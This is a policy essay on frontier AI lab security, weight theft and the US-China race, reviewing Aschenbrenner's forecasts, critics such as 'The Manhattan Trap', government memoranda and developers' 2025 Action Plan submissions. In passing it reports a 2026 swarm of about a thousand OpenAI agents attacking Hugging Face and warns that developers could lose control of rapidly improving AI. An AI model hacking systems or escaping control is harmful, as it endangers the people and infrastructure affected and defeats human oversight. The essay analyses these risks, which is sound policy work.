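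Aschenbrenner accepted that a 10 per cent slowdown from these security measures could hurt one lab competing with others, but argued that the country would do better to keep an advantage growing at 90 per cent of full speed than to have all of it stolen. This supports rules that bind every lab, although he did not draft any. His argument compares losing nothing with losing everything. Real security would reduce leaks without ending them, and a leak would not expose everything, so how much slowdown is worth accepting depends on how much theft each measure prevents, which nobody has measured.

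In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and a government AGI project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure location, the main labs would "voluntarily" merge, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He did not think this had to mean literal nationalisation. The government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government.

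Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, but the chapter also recommends the government project it predicts. He called the project the only sane option and wrote that an earlier start would be better. One reason he gave was that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be the world's most powerful weapon. He preferred to rely on courts, Congress and the military chain of command, and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's leading officials. He also feared that regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, in which officials might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run while a rival caught up.

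A reader can accept the security programme without accepting the government project. The claims about espionage and the limits of private defence support guards, clearances and NSA testing, all of which a private lab can have. Defence contractors already guard military secrets under government rules without the government running their research. The case for state direction also requires believing that superintelligence will be a weapon first and a product second, and that a government would handle it more safely than supervised companies would. Aschenbrenner argued that security alone was nearly enough to require a government project, but his evidence shows only that a lab facing China's full effort would need the state's help.

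### Whether AGI was close

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in the security publication Lawfare that August, Kannegieter (2024) argued that Aschenbrenner's timeline depended on four leaps of faith: that GPT-4 was as clever as a bright high-school student, that models could reason, that training data would not run short, and that researchers would stop models from making things up. The best model at the time scored 43 per cent on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84 per cent, and GPT-4 never exceeded 10 per cent accuracy on arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits. Kannegieter also pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis.

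Most of the technical case is now out of date. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, later in 2024. Dubach records that the top score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 60 per cent when Aschenbrenner wrote to 94 per cent in May 2026. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, told a Senate subcommittee that AI now wrote almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

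The date may still prove slightly early. Kokotajlo gave about a 50 per cent chance that AI would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with their own scenario, which also placed the decisive year in 2027. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Others expect superintelligence sooner. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts thought it might come the following year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, describes a letter that Aschenbrenner sent to his fund's investors the same month, predicting three years' worth of progress in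 2027. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in that forecast because of his fund's bets.

Kannegieter's warning about policy has held up better than his technical claims. He wrote that leaders who think the decisive year is near can justify nearly anything, from nationalising labs to shutting out foreign researchers, and that such steps could stifle the collaboration that makes AI safer. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that if hardware and data centres that can protect weights take years to build, a later date for AGI gives labs a chance to finish the work and no reason to postpone it. But this defends only the security programme. A few extra years weaken the case for an emergency government project, because they leave time to try something less drastic.

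### Whether the framing helps to create the race

Other critics accepted that AI might advance quickly but objected to how Aschenbrenner described the danger. They drew on securitisation theory from international relations, which holds that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees. Extraordinary measures then become acceptable. Aschenbrenner presented China as the threat and the United States as what needed protecting. The critics argued that if American officials adopted that view, Chinese officials would see a rival seeking military dominance and respond in kind, so his forecast of a race would help to cause one.

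The critics relied on the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist who had studied earlier dangers to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons. He found that great powers tended to neglect the shared danger when they treated it as a contest between nations. The critics also doubted that a country that had raced for a lead would use it to work on safety, and noted that the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* made a similar complaint about a 2025 strategy paper on superintelligence, arguing that AI's move into national security was not inevitable and that nobody should treat it as if it were.

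The evidence on China's behaviour favours the critics. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although belief in a race had become common in the United States. Aschenbrenner's own remark that Beijing had probably not yet woken up to AGI also supports the critics, because loud American talk of military dominance might prompt China to take AGI more seriously.

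In Aschenbrenner's defence, the technology itself would drive the competition, since both governments will see what the models can do and draw their own conclusions with or without his essay. Theft from American labs also began before he published, as the Google case shows. The critics largely concede the point about theft and accept that better cybersecurity and tighter control of weights could be useful, but they want governments to pursue these measures through ordinary politics. Their objection therefore applies mainly to the government project and its wartime language, and much less to background checks. That the project has been slow to arrive also suggests that the critics overestimated how much one essay could do.

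### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence from the assumptions used to justify it. It accepts that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence. If the rival could steal the results, it would keep pace and the United States would gain nothing from the project. If security was too good for that, the rival would have reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished.

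By this argument, lab security, Aschenbrenner's most practical demand, could itself cause a war. Katzke and Futerman added that extreme security could drive away talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places that a single strike could destroy. They considered three ways out of the dilemma and thought none helped. The rival might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that being careful could mean losing it.

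They identified two further dangers. An advantage large enough to overwhelm every army would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when developers would be most likely to lose control of it. Even a controllable superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, which could end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to refrain from racing if the other does too. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival will refrain, refraining is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so refraining is better when *p* is above one in nine. Verification of an agreement could therefore work even if it were far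 from perfect. The enormous data centres that a superintelligence project would need are also visible to satellites.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 2. Aschenbrenner believes that a clear American lead would be the safest outcome, so he values a solo victory above mutual restraint. Changing the 2 to 12 to reflect that view makes racing the better choice whatever the rival does. He had also already argued, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, that a treaty would not hold. In his view, Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little, whereas a few months of secret work on AI could be decisive. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that verification would become harder if better algorithms shrank the data centres needed for training or if developers could spread the training over many sites.

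The threat of attack is uncertain too. Rendall and colleagues agreed that a race would be dangerous, but they doubted that a nuclear power would start a war over a rival's data centres while most politicians still regarded superintelligence as science fiction. They thought an attack much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Aschenbrenner also expected strong incentives to strike first at that stage. He hoped the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win, but a losing rival would have the most reason to attack at that same point.

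The cooperative route also needs secure labs, because an agreement between two governments would mean little if a third could steal a finished model's weights. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) has since set out such a route, in which action by Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence until 2040.

### The predictions by December 2026

Aschenbrenner's firmest prediction about security was that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. In the *New Yorker* that November, Stephen Witt listed Chinese spies targeting AI companies among the predictions that had come true (quoted in Varun, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2026). Being targeted is a much weaker claim than losing the breakthroughs, and outsiders can seldom confirm a theft that both thief and victim have reason to hide. Chinese progress doesn't show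 whether a theft occurred either. Dubach takes the R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built on a fraction of the leading American labs' budgets and released in January 2025, as evidence that methods also spread through published papers and reverse engineering.

He also expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, and thought that the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs would probably help trigger the government project. Something like that demonstration happened in 2026, when a swarm of about a thousand OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No spy scandal has yet led to a government project.

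A congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project in November 2024, sooner than Aschenbrenner had predicted Washington would take up the idea. But nothing on the scale he described had begun by December 2026. Dubach found that by May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and no coalition of democracies had formed. The June 2026 executive order left the companies in charge of developing their models, and in September Kokotajlo was still describing Anthropic and OpenAI as racing each other. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it has not failed yet.

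The arrangements that did emerge were closer to Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing. The government became a customer and adviser of the labs but did not interfere in their management. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and its Claude became the first AI model authorised for classified networks. The voluntary help offered in the president's 2026 security memorandum also resembles the milder items on Aschenbrenner's security list.

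The government's trade policy moved away from what Aschenbrenner had wanted. He had praised chip export controls and insisted that the largest data centres belonged in the United States and not in dictatorships. According to Dubach, in 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a rule limiting the worldwide spread of AI chips, approved the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and announced that Nvidia could sell some powerful chips to China in return for a 25 per cent share of the revenue.

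## From catastrophic risk to competition with China, late 2024 to early 2025

In 2023 and early 2024, people who wanted tighter security at frontier labs warned above all that a stolen model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. By early 2025, the argument that theft could end the United States' lead over China in AI had also become prominent. Aschenbrenner had made that argument in June 2024 as part of a forecast about superintelligence, but it soon appeared in documents that did not depend on his forecast being right.

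Either catastrophic risk or competition with China would alone justify securing model weights, but the two reasons have different implications for which thieves matter most and how much a government should demand of the company that holds the weights.

### A lead to maintain

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made protecting American AI from foreign intelligence services government policy, "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities", and committed the government to helping companies where necessary. In a speech on the memorandum, reported by FedScoop, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned that adopting AI too slowly risked "squandering our hard-earned lead". The memorandum's public text names no country, but Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University's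 research centre CSET, thought rivalry with China was part of the motive.

Biden's memorandum also changed the test for what needed protecting, which in his 2023 executive order had been how much harm a model could do. The memorandum covers "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would save someone else much of the money and effort needed to recreate or use a model's capabilities. These include model weights and, in some cases, training data and code.

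Biden's national security memorandum on AI assigned tasks only to government agencies and placed no new duties on labs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The committee that screens foreign investment would consider whether a deal exposed training techniques or weights. The NSA, CISA and the FBI were to publish unclassified advice on AI vulnerabilities where appropriate, under a clause reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy. The American Institute of Physics noted that most of the deadlines fell after Biden left office. Even the 90-day review of intelligence priorities was due two days after his term ended.

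Biden's memorandum still addressed catastrophic misuse, but separately from theft, which it treated as a threat to the American lead. To address misuse, the AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. RAND's Sella Nevo, by contrast, had treated theft and misuse as one problem.

Less than a month later, a congressional advisory body treated leading in AI as a goal in itself. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts government orders ahead of all others.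 Aschenbrenner had wanted a government project partly because he thought nothing less could keep the technology from China, but the Commission's recommendation included no measures to make labs more secure.

The Commission's evidence for a race also drew criticism. The Obsolete Newsletter called it "threadbare". According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the Commission judged the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one critical technology to another. That comparison gives little information about AGI. In October 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already written that frontier AI "isn't the Manhattan Project", because private companies made most of the decisions and sold mostly to other private companies (CNAS, 2024).

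### DeepSeek and the thin lead

CNAS published *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office and DeepSeek released its R1 model. CNAS urged the new administration to cut red tape and speed up the building of power plants and data centres, but argued that this would be futile if adversaries could steal the model weights. It said China had an especially strong motive to steal them because export controls limited its access to the chips needed to train the most advanced models. Anthropic soon made the same point.

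CNAS wanted the NSA, CISA, NIST and the AI Safety Institute to work with companies on stronger security protocols for frontier facilities, and to verify them. It proposed using a mechanism in Biden's new chip-export rule to hold foreign data centres that imported large numbers of American chips to comparable standards. It also asked for explicit legal authority to keep dangerous next-generation models from adversaries when technical safeguards fell short, and wanted this to be a priority for Trump's first hundred days.

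R1 made the American lead look much smaller than officials had assumed. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece published in The Cipher Brief in the first half of 2025, cited DeepSeek's success as proof that the lead was fragile and put it at seven to ten months. Its main concern was unreleased models, because these were the furthest ahead. A Chinese developer who stole one could reproduce its abilities cheaply through distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and so get around the chip controls. DeepSeek had already distilled R1 into smaller models.

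But R1 is weak evidence for lab security, because it suggested that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier without stealing any weights. In that case, even perfect security at American labs would not have preserved their lead. Some people claimed that DeepSeek had trained its earlier V3 model on ChatGPT's outputs. An isolated data centre would not prevent that, because the lab sells access to those outputs.

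A thin lead also shortens the time a secret is worth keeping. If China is seven months behind, stolen weights save it about seven months, and after that the theft hardly matters, so the lead is a reason to protect the newest work urgently. A model that can help design a pathogen stays dangerous however old it is, so the risk of misuse is a reason to protect some models indefinitely.

### Three measures, before and after

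The closest comparison is between two Senate proposals backed by the same four senators. In April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of frontier AI to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). In December, they and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

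Despite its title, the bill proposed the kind of mandate Gladstone AI might have welcomed. CISA, with the NSA and NIST, would choose cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights. Developers of covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to meet them or face fines of up to $1 million a day. A new office in the Commerce Department could block a model's release if its developer had not done enough to address the risk of weapons or cyberattacks.

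The bill's findings concern weapons and hardly mention economic rivalry. The interest in staying ahead was not new in December, since both the bill and the earlier text say that American industry should be able to "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries". Safety advocates saw the bill as addressing their concerns. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, called it the first comprehensive legislation on the "existential risks posed by AI", and the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* praised it in similar terms.

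| Measure | Earlier reason | Later reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Company commitments, July 2023: weights are core intellectual property, exposed to "cyber and insider threats" | White House, October 2024: foreign states want American AI, and the United States must keep its lead |
| Binding rules for developers | Office of Senator Jack Reed, April 2024: "extreme risks" from four kinds of weapon or attack | U.S. Senate, December 2024: nearly the same risks, under the title "Preserving American Dominance" |
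| Treating AI as critical infrastructure and sharing threat information | Anthropic, July 2023: "highly resourced malicious cyber actors" | The Cipher Brief, 2025: Chinese theft and sabotage threaten "U.S. technological superiority" |

The wording changed most on critical infrastructure, although the proposal itself barely changed. Anthropic had proposed a sub-sector, while the later Cipher Brief piece calls for a full sector for AI and advanced computing, with a lead agency and an ISAC, a body through which companies and government exchange threat information. The piece also emphasizes lost intellectual property, which had worried Anthropic's security chief less than misuse, and cites an FBI estimate that Chinese theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year.

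### Guarding against terrorists and leaving superpowers exposed

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) focused on competition with China but rejected trying to keep China out of the labs. It proposed defending labs against well-resourced terrorist groups and against insiders who might leak a model on principle. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

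They thought security against the most capable states was implausible and not worth the sacrifices it would require. It could take years of extreme effort. Chinese nationals made up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and many other researchers would struggle to get a clearance. Expelling these researchers would send talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. They also argued that terrorists were far more likely than a rival superpower to use a stolen model to make a biological weapon. Their target was closest to RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, while Aschenbrenner and others who worried about China had been asking for SL4 or SL5.

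Their theory of deterrence gives them another reason to stop there. They expected rivals to sabotage the projects of any state that seemed close to dominance through AI, first through spying and hidden tampering, then through open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Because it works only if each side can reach the other's projects, Hendrycks and colleagues favoured formal understandings against fortifying data centres, by analogy with the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the theory and, like Katzke and Futerman, warns that strong security could invite an attack, because once sabotage stopped working, states would have only missiles left to threaten with.

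Hendrycks and colleagues had a narrower aim but still asked a lot of government. They wanted it to share intelligence on foreign hacking methods and to require penetration tests, in which hired attackers probe a lab's defences. They also wanted it to loosen the employment laws that limit background checks and to pass on information about dismissed staff who posed a high security risk. Their list for companies begins with modest measures such as multifactor logins, automatic screen locks and closed blinds during internal presentations.

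The weak point is the assumption that a lab can stop terrorists from stealing its models while leaving them vulnerable to superpowers. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone was enough to spy on most AI companies. A rich enough terrorist group might buy such a flaw. Each state that steals a model creates another copy for terrorists to steal, in a place where American rules do not apply.

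### Open-weight models

If the worry is biological weapons, publishing a dangerous model is as bad as having it stolen. The senators' bill followed this reasoning. It counted an open release as deployment, so the new office would have been able to review the model for 90 days and forbid its publication. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They thought publishing such a model might be a far greater threat than its theft by a rival superpower.

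Concern about China was used to argue both against and for open models. The Cipher Brief piece objected that the Chinese military already used American open models, and CNAS reported that China was exploring such uses. But R1 was also an open-weight model, free for anyone to build on, and its popularity gave supporters of openness a patriotic argument. Just Security summarised submissions made to the White House that March. In one, the Center for Data Innovation pointed out that many developers in Africa already preferred DeepSeek, and urged the government to resist undue restrictions on open weights. In another, the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that restrictions would leave the field to foreign adversaries.

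In January, CNAS wanted oversight only for models likely to pose serious national security risks, and judged that current open models gave China no meaningful advantage over what it could build itself. By March, it also wanted the United States to stay at the frontier of open models and to release versions of Chinese open models with the censorship removed.

### Whether one reason replaced the other

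The competitive argument predated these documents. In the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2021 *Final Report*, the executive director described the commission's task from Congress as maintaining the American advantage in AI. By May 2024, Gladstone AI and RAND had also warned of theft by foreign rivals.

Concern about catastrophic risk also persisted. Biden's memorandum has detailed plans for testing, CNAS wanted the AI Safety Institute to give priority to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and Hendrycks and colleagues built their security proposals around terrorism. Concern about the lead over China replaced concern about catastrophic risk only in the Commission's main recommendation and, for the most part, in the Cipher Brief piece. The other texts included both concerns and usually gave the lead over China higher priority.

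A change of audience explains some of the shift. CNAS was writing for an incoming administration hostile to regulation, and it presented AI safety research as a way to protect American leadership from a loss of public confidence like the one that followed nuclear accidents. But Biden signed his memorandum before the election, so the change of audience can't explain all of it.

### Support for security, but not for duties

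Even a senator who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is science fiction can accept the argument from competition, since it only requires objecting to China stealing a model that cost an American company hundreds of millions of dollars. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China at a time when neither Congress nor the administration intended to regulate AI much. In that climate, CNAS could call for lighter regulation and verified lab security in the same document, presenting both as ways to outcompete China.

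It is harder to show how much support this gained for security. The Commission's unanimous vote was for a race, not for security. The senators gained one more sponsor between April and December, but their bill lapsed, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. They had introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, so its failure is poor evidence about the appeal of its title.

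The competitive argument may also have made it harder to impose duties on American firms. Regulation is a natural response for people who see a frontier lab as a possible source of catastrophe, but those worried about China see it as a national asset and a victim of espionage, so they are more likely to favor helping it. The Cipher Brief piece proposed intelligence briefings and voluntary guidelines for domestic labs, and raised the possibility of requirements only for models stored or trained abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues described opponents of regulation who went further, rejecting any requirement on AI companies and arguing that it would let China win.

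That conclusion doesn't hold for every rule. A rule that delays a model's release might reduce the United States' lead, but one that stops China from copying the model protects it. CNAS and the senators both recognized this, and called for verified or binding security as a way to protect the American advantage. The bill's weakness was that it combined the two kinds of rule, which gave companies that objected to release reviews a reason to oppose the security standards as well.

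Trump made no such distinction when, on the day CNAS published its agenda, he revoked Biden's 2023 order, security reporting included.

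## What AI developers asked for in 2025

After Trump's revocation, the federal government no longer required frontier labs even to describe how they protected their model weights. Seventeen days later, his administration asked the public for advice on its AI Action Plan, and the largest developers replied in March 2025. They agreed that the United States had to stay ahead in AI, but differed on how much help labs needed with security and what labs should accept in return.

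### Anthropic's security requests

Anthropic (2025) gave lab security a section of its own, which neither OpenAI nor Google did. The company expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and its reply of 6 March asked the government to:

- set up classified and unclassified channels for exchanging threat information with labs, similar to the ISACs of critical infrastructure sectors;
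- have intelligence agencies, including those of close allies, work with labs to monitor what adversaries can do;
- make foreign AI development a top priority for intelligence collection;
- speed up security clearances for people in the industry;
- have NIST write cyber and physical security standards for the clusters that train and run models;
- have NIST write standards for confidential computing, the technology RAND's experts had favoured for protecting weights in use;
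- encourage stronger security through requirements in federal contracts;
- study what advanced security might become appropriate for highly agentic models, meaning those that can carry out long tasks on their own.

The first four requests are for intelligence and the clearances needed to receive it. Labs would also report to the government how foreign actors misused their models, which developers are well placed to notice. The study Anthropic wanted from the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence would consider how to keep control of such models and how to prevent their theft.

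Anthropic said in 2023 that mandates might eventually be appropriate, but it proposed none in its 2025 security section. Only the contract terms would be binding, and they would apply to systems "supporting federal government deployments". A lab could meet them by securing the servers behind its government service without improving security at its training cluster, which holds the newer model and is the better target. The NIST standards would help protect the training cluster only if companies chose to follow them or a later law required it. Anthropic went further on testing, writing that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI posed them. It said government first needed the means to gather and judge that evidence.

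Anthropic's main argument for securing labs was that the theft of "even a single frontier model" could significantly harm the whole system of US export controls that deny China advanced chips. Training runs thousands of these chips for months to produce a single file, so a thief who copies the file gets the result without owning any of the chips.

Anthropic's claim that one theft could wreck the system of chip controls is right about training but overstated about what comes afterwards. A thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, and more of them to train its successor, so a single theft would cancel the effect of the controls on one generation of models. Anthropic stressed the value of such chips elsewhere in the same reply, where it asked the government to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the controls. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's best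 chips at initial training but excels at generating text, and newer training methods involve generating a lot of it. Stolen weights would therefore help China most if it could also buy chips to run them on. Lab security and chip controls support each other, which seems a better reason for wanting both than the one Anthropic gave.

In Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, the journalist Casey Newton compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because the company presented its worries about AI in the language of national security. Newton disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. The comparison fits the passages on biological weapons in Anthropic's reply better than the section on labs, since espionage by a foreign state is a national security matter however a company describes it.

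### OpenAI's exchange

OpenAI replied a week later, when its vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed a partnership with government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a remodelled AI Safety Institute. Companies would get a single "front door" to the national security agencies and classified intelligence on threats such as economic espionage by China. The government would learn about the risks and abilities of new models and could test them on its own secure premises.

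OpenAI also wanted Congress to exempt participating companies from state rules "that focus on frontier model security", and cited California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024, as an example. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills by early March.

OpenAI's proposal would have exempted participating companies from state rules but set no minimum standard for their security, so a company could join, ignore the intelligence it received and keep its exemption. There is a reasonable case for leaving espionage to Washington, since states have no foreign intelligence services and fifty sets of security rules could conflict, but that case supports replacing state rules with a federal one, which OpenAI did not offer. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had been calling loudly for AI legislation a year or two earlier, and that most leading developers had already promised the Biden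 administration the testing that OpenAI was now offering.

OpenAI was more willing to accept security requirements for data centres abroad. It suggested that data centres in friendly countries might have to maintain model weight security, cybersecurity and personnel controls, avoid Chinese equipment, and have no dealings with China's military or intelligence services. Countries that had let restricted chips reach China would face stricter terms. These conditions were part of a plan to sell chips without limit to more countries, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to offer them. OpenAI had thus identified controls it thought a data centre needed, but it proposed no such requirements for data centres in the United States.

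Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for faster clearances, but for different purposes. Anthropic wanted individuals cleared so that they could cooperate with intelligence agencies. OpenAI wanted faster facility clearances so that labs could build custom models for national security agencies. These clearances allow a whole company to do classified work and could take a year or more to obtain. OpenAI also complained that federal security reviews of cloud products took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial sector. A facility clearance would have applied government security rules to the part of a lab that did classified work, so OpenAI's plans for federal business might also have improved its security.

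### Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) deals with lab security mainly in one paragraph of a chapter on government purchasing. Google wanted the government to share more threat information with industry and to work with companies on research into data centre security, chip security and confidential computing. It also wanted NIST to create voluntary evaluations and guidelines for security protocols. Like OpenAI, it asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Google opposed any duty to disclose information that could give adversaries a "roadmap" for getting around a model's protections. That is a fair objection to public disclosure, but a much weaker one to confidential reporting to government.

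Microsoft emphasised infrastructure. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), a summary of its reply called for faster permits, a stronger electricity grid, support for NIST, and priority for the cybersecurity of AI applications. Its clearest security proposal was in a blog post by its president, Brad Smith, about Biden's rule on chip exports. According to Fortune, Microsoft wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources to enforce the rule's requirement that the most advanced chips be used only in data centres the US government had certified as secure. It hoped this would stop Chinese companies from renting computing power from small providers in Asia and the Middle East that asked few questions about their customers.

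Meta spent most of its reply defending open-weight models. In passages quoted by Platformer, it told the government that export controls on such models would take the United States out of the race and let Chinese companies like DeepSeek set the standard the world builds on. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* adds that Meta urged federal agencies to use open models and warned that differing state rules would raise costs. Neither account mentions Meta asking for help protecting labs.

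The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Response to the Request for Information*, dated 14 March 2025, asked the government to fund the science of testing AI, work with foreign institutes such as Britain's, and build test facilities at places like Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons. It also asked for security agencies to share information with one another, and for government experts to evaluate models with the developers' consent. The Forum has its own programme on securing frontier models, but it did not ask for a security mandate or make any specific request about theft.

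The table counts only legal or contractual obligations as duties, so voluntary testing does not appear in that column.

| Developer | Help wanted from government | Duties accepted | Relief sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threat intelligence; faster staff clearances; NIST standards for clusters and confidential computing | Security terms in federal contracts; compulsory testing if evidence shows critical risks | Faster permits for energy and data centres |
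| OpenAI | Classified threat intelligence; one point of contact; faster company clearances | None at home; weight and personnel security at data centres abroad | Exemption from state laws on frontier model security; faster approval of AI tools for federal use |
| Google | Threat information; joint research on data centre security and confidential computing | None specific to lab security | Federal override of state laws on frontier models; no liability for customers' misuse |
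| Microsoft | Support for NIST; better enforcement of chip export rules | US certification of data centres abroad that hold the best chips | More countries free of chip limits; faster permits |
| Meta | Federal use of open models | None reported | No export controls on open models; fewer conflicting state rules |
| Frontier Model Forum | Research on testing; government evaluations; coordination among agencies | None | None |

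### What a company's business explains

Meta's position is the easiest to explain because it gives its weights away. Export controls on open models would threaten its strategy, while a federal programme to guard weights would offer it little. In a March 2024 filing, before DeepSeek became a patriotic argument for open models, Meta (2024) had already urged NTIA to stress their importance to national security and to continue existing work, including the voluntary commitments. Lab security is still relevant to Meta, because its unpublished training methods could be stolen.

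OpenAI and Google made much of their requests in the hope of winning federal business, since both wanted agencies to approve and buy their products sooner. Meta wanted government customers too. In September, Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) announced an arrangement that gave agencies easier access to its Llama models, and emphasised that agencies would keep full control of their data. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own machines depends more on its own security than on the developer's.

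Anthropic was just as keen to sell to government, but it asked for contract terms that would make selling harder. It may have expected to meet those terms more easily than its rivals, as it may have with the measures it recommended in 2023. But the standards it wanted for training clusters did not exist yet, so it could not know how much meeting them would cost.

Microsoft's size helps to explain its support for certified data centres. Microsoft's *Winning the AI race* puts the company's spending on AI infrastructure at more than $80 billion in a single fiscal year. A company building on that scale can spread the cost of certification over many sites, but the small providers it complained about cannot. Google designs chips and operates data centres, so its interest in joint research on both also makes sense.

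None of this explains why Anthropic and OpenAI differed. Both sold access to closed models, wanted federal customers, and told the government that extremely capable AI was near. Yet OpenAI sought an exemption from state security rules, while Anthropic proposed new federal requirements. The Forum's mild reply is poor evidence of what any single member wanted, because a joint text can contain only what every member will tolerate. It left out nearly all the security requests that Anthropic, a member, had made eight days earlier.

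### Anthropic and OpenAI after the Action Plan

On the day the White House published the Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed the plan's attention to security coordination and said many of its recommendations reflected the company's own. Anthropic urged the government to keep investing in CAISI but did not repeat its March requests for cluster standards and contract terms. It criticized the plan for doing too little about transparency and the administration for having just reversed its policy on exporting H20 chips to China.

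The government's reversal on H20 chip exports to China complicated Anthropic's argument about theft. Stealing a model does less damage to export controls that the government has already relaxed, but more H20s in China would make a stolen model more useful there.

Anthropic was now asking for a legal duty without waiting for further evidence. Leading developers would have to report publicly on their safety tests and on what their models could do, ideally under one national standard, but the duty would not have required anyone to protect model weights. Anthropic also continued to oppose proposals to block state laws if the federal government failed to act, and on this it disagreed with OpenAI.

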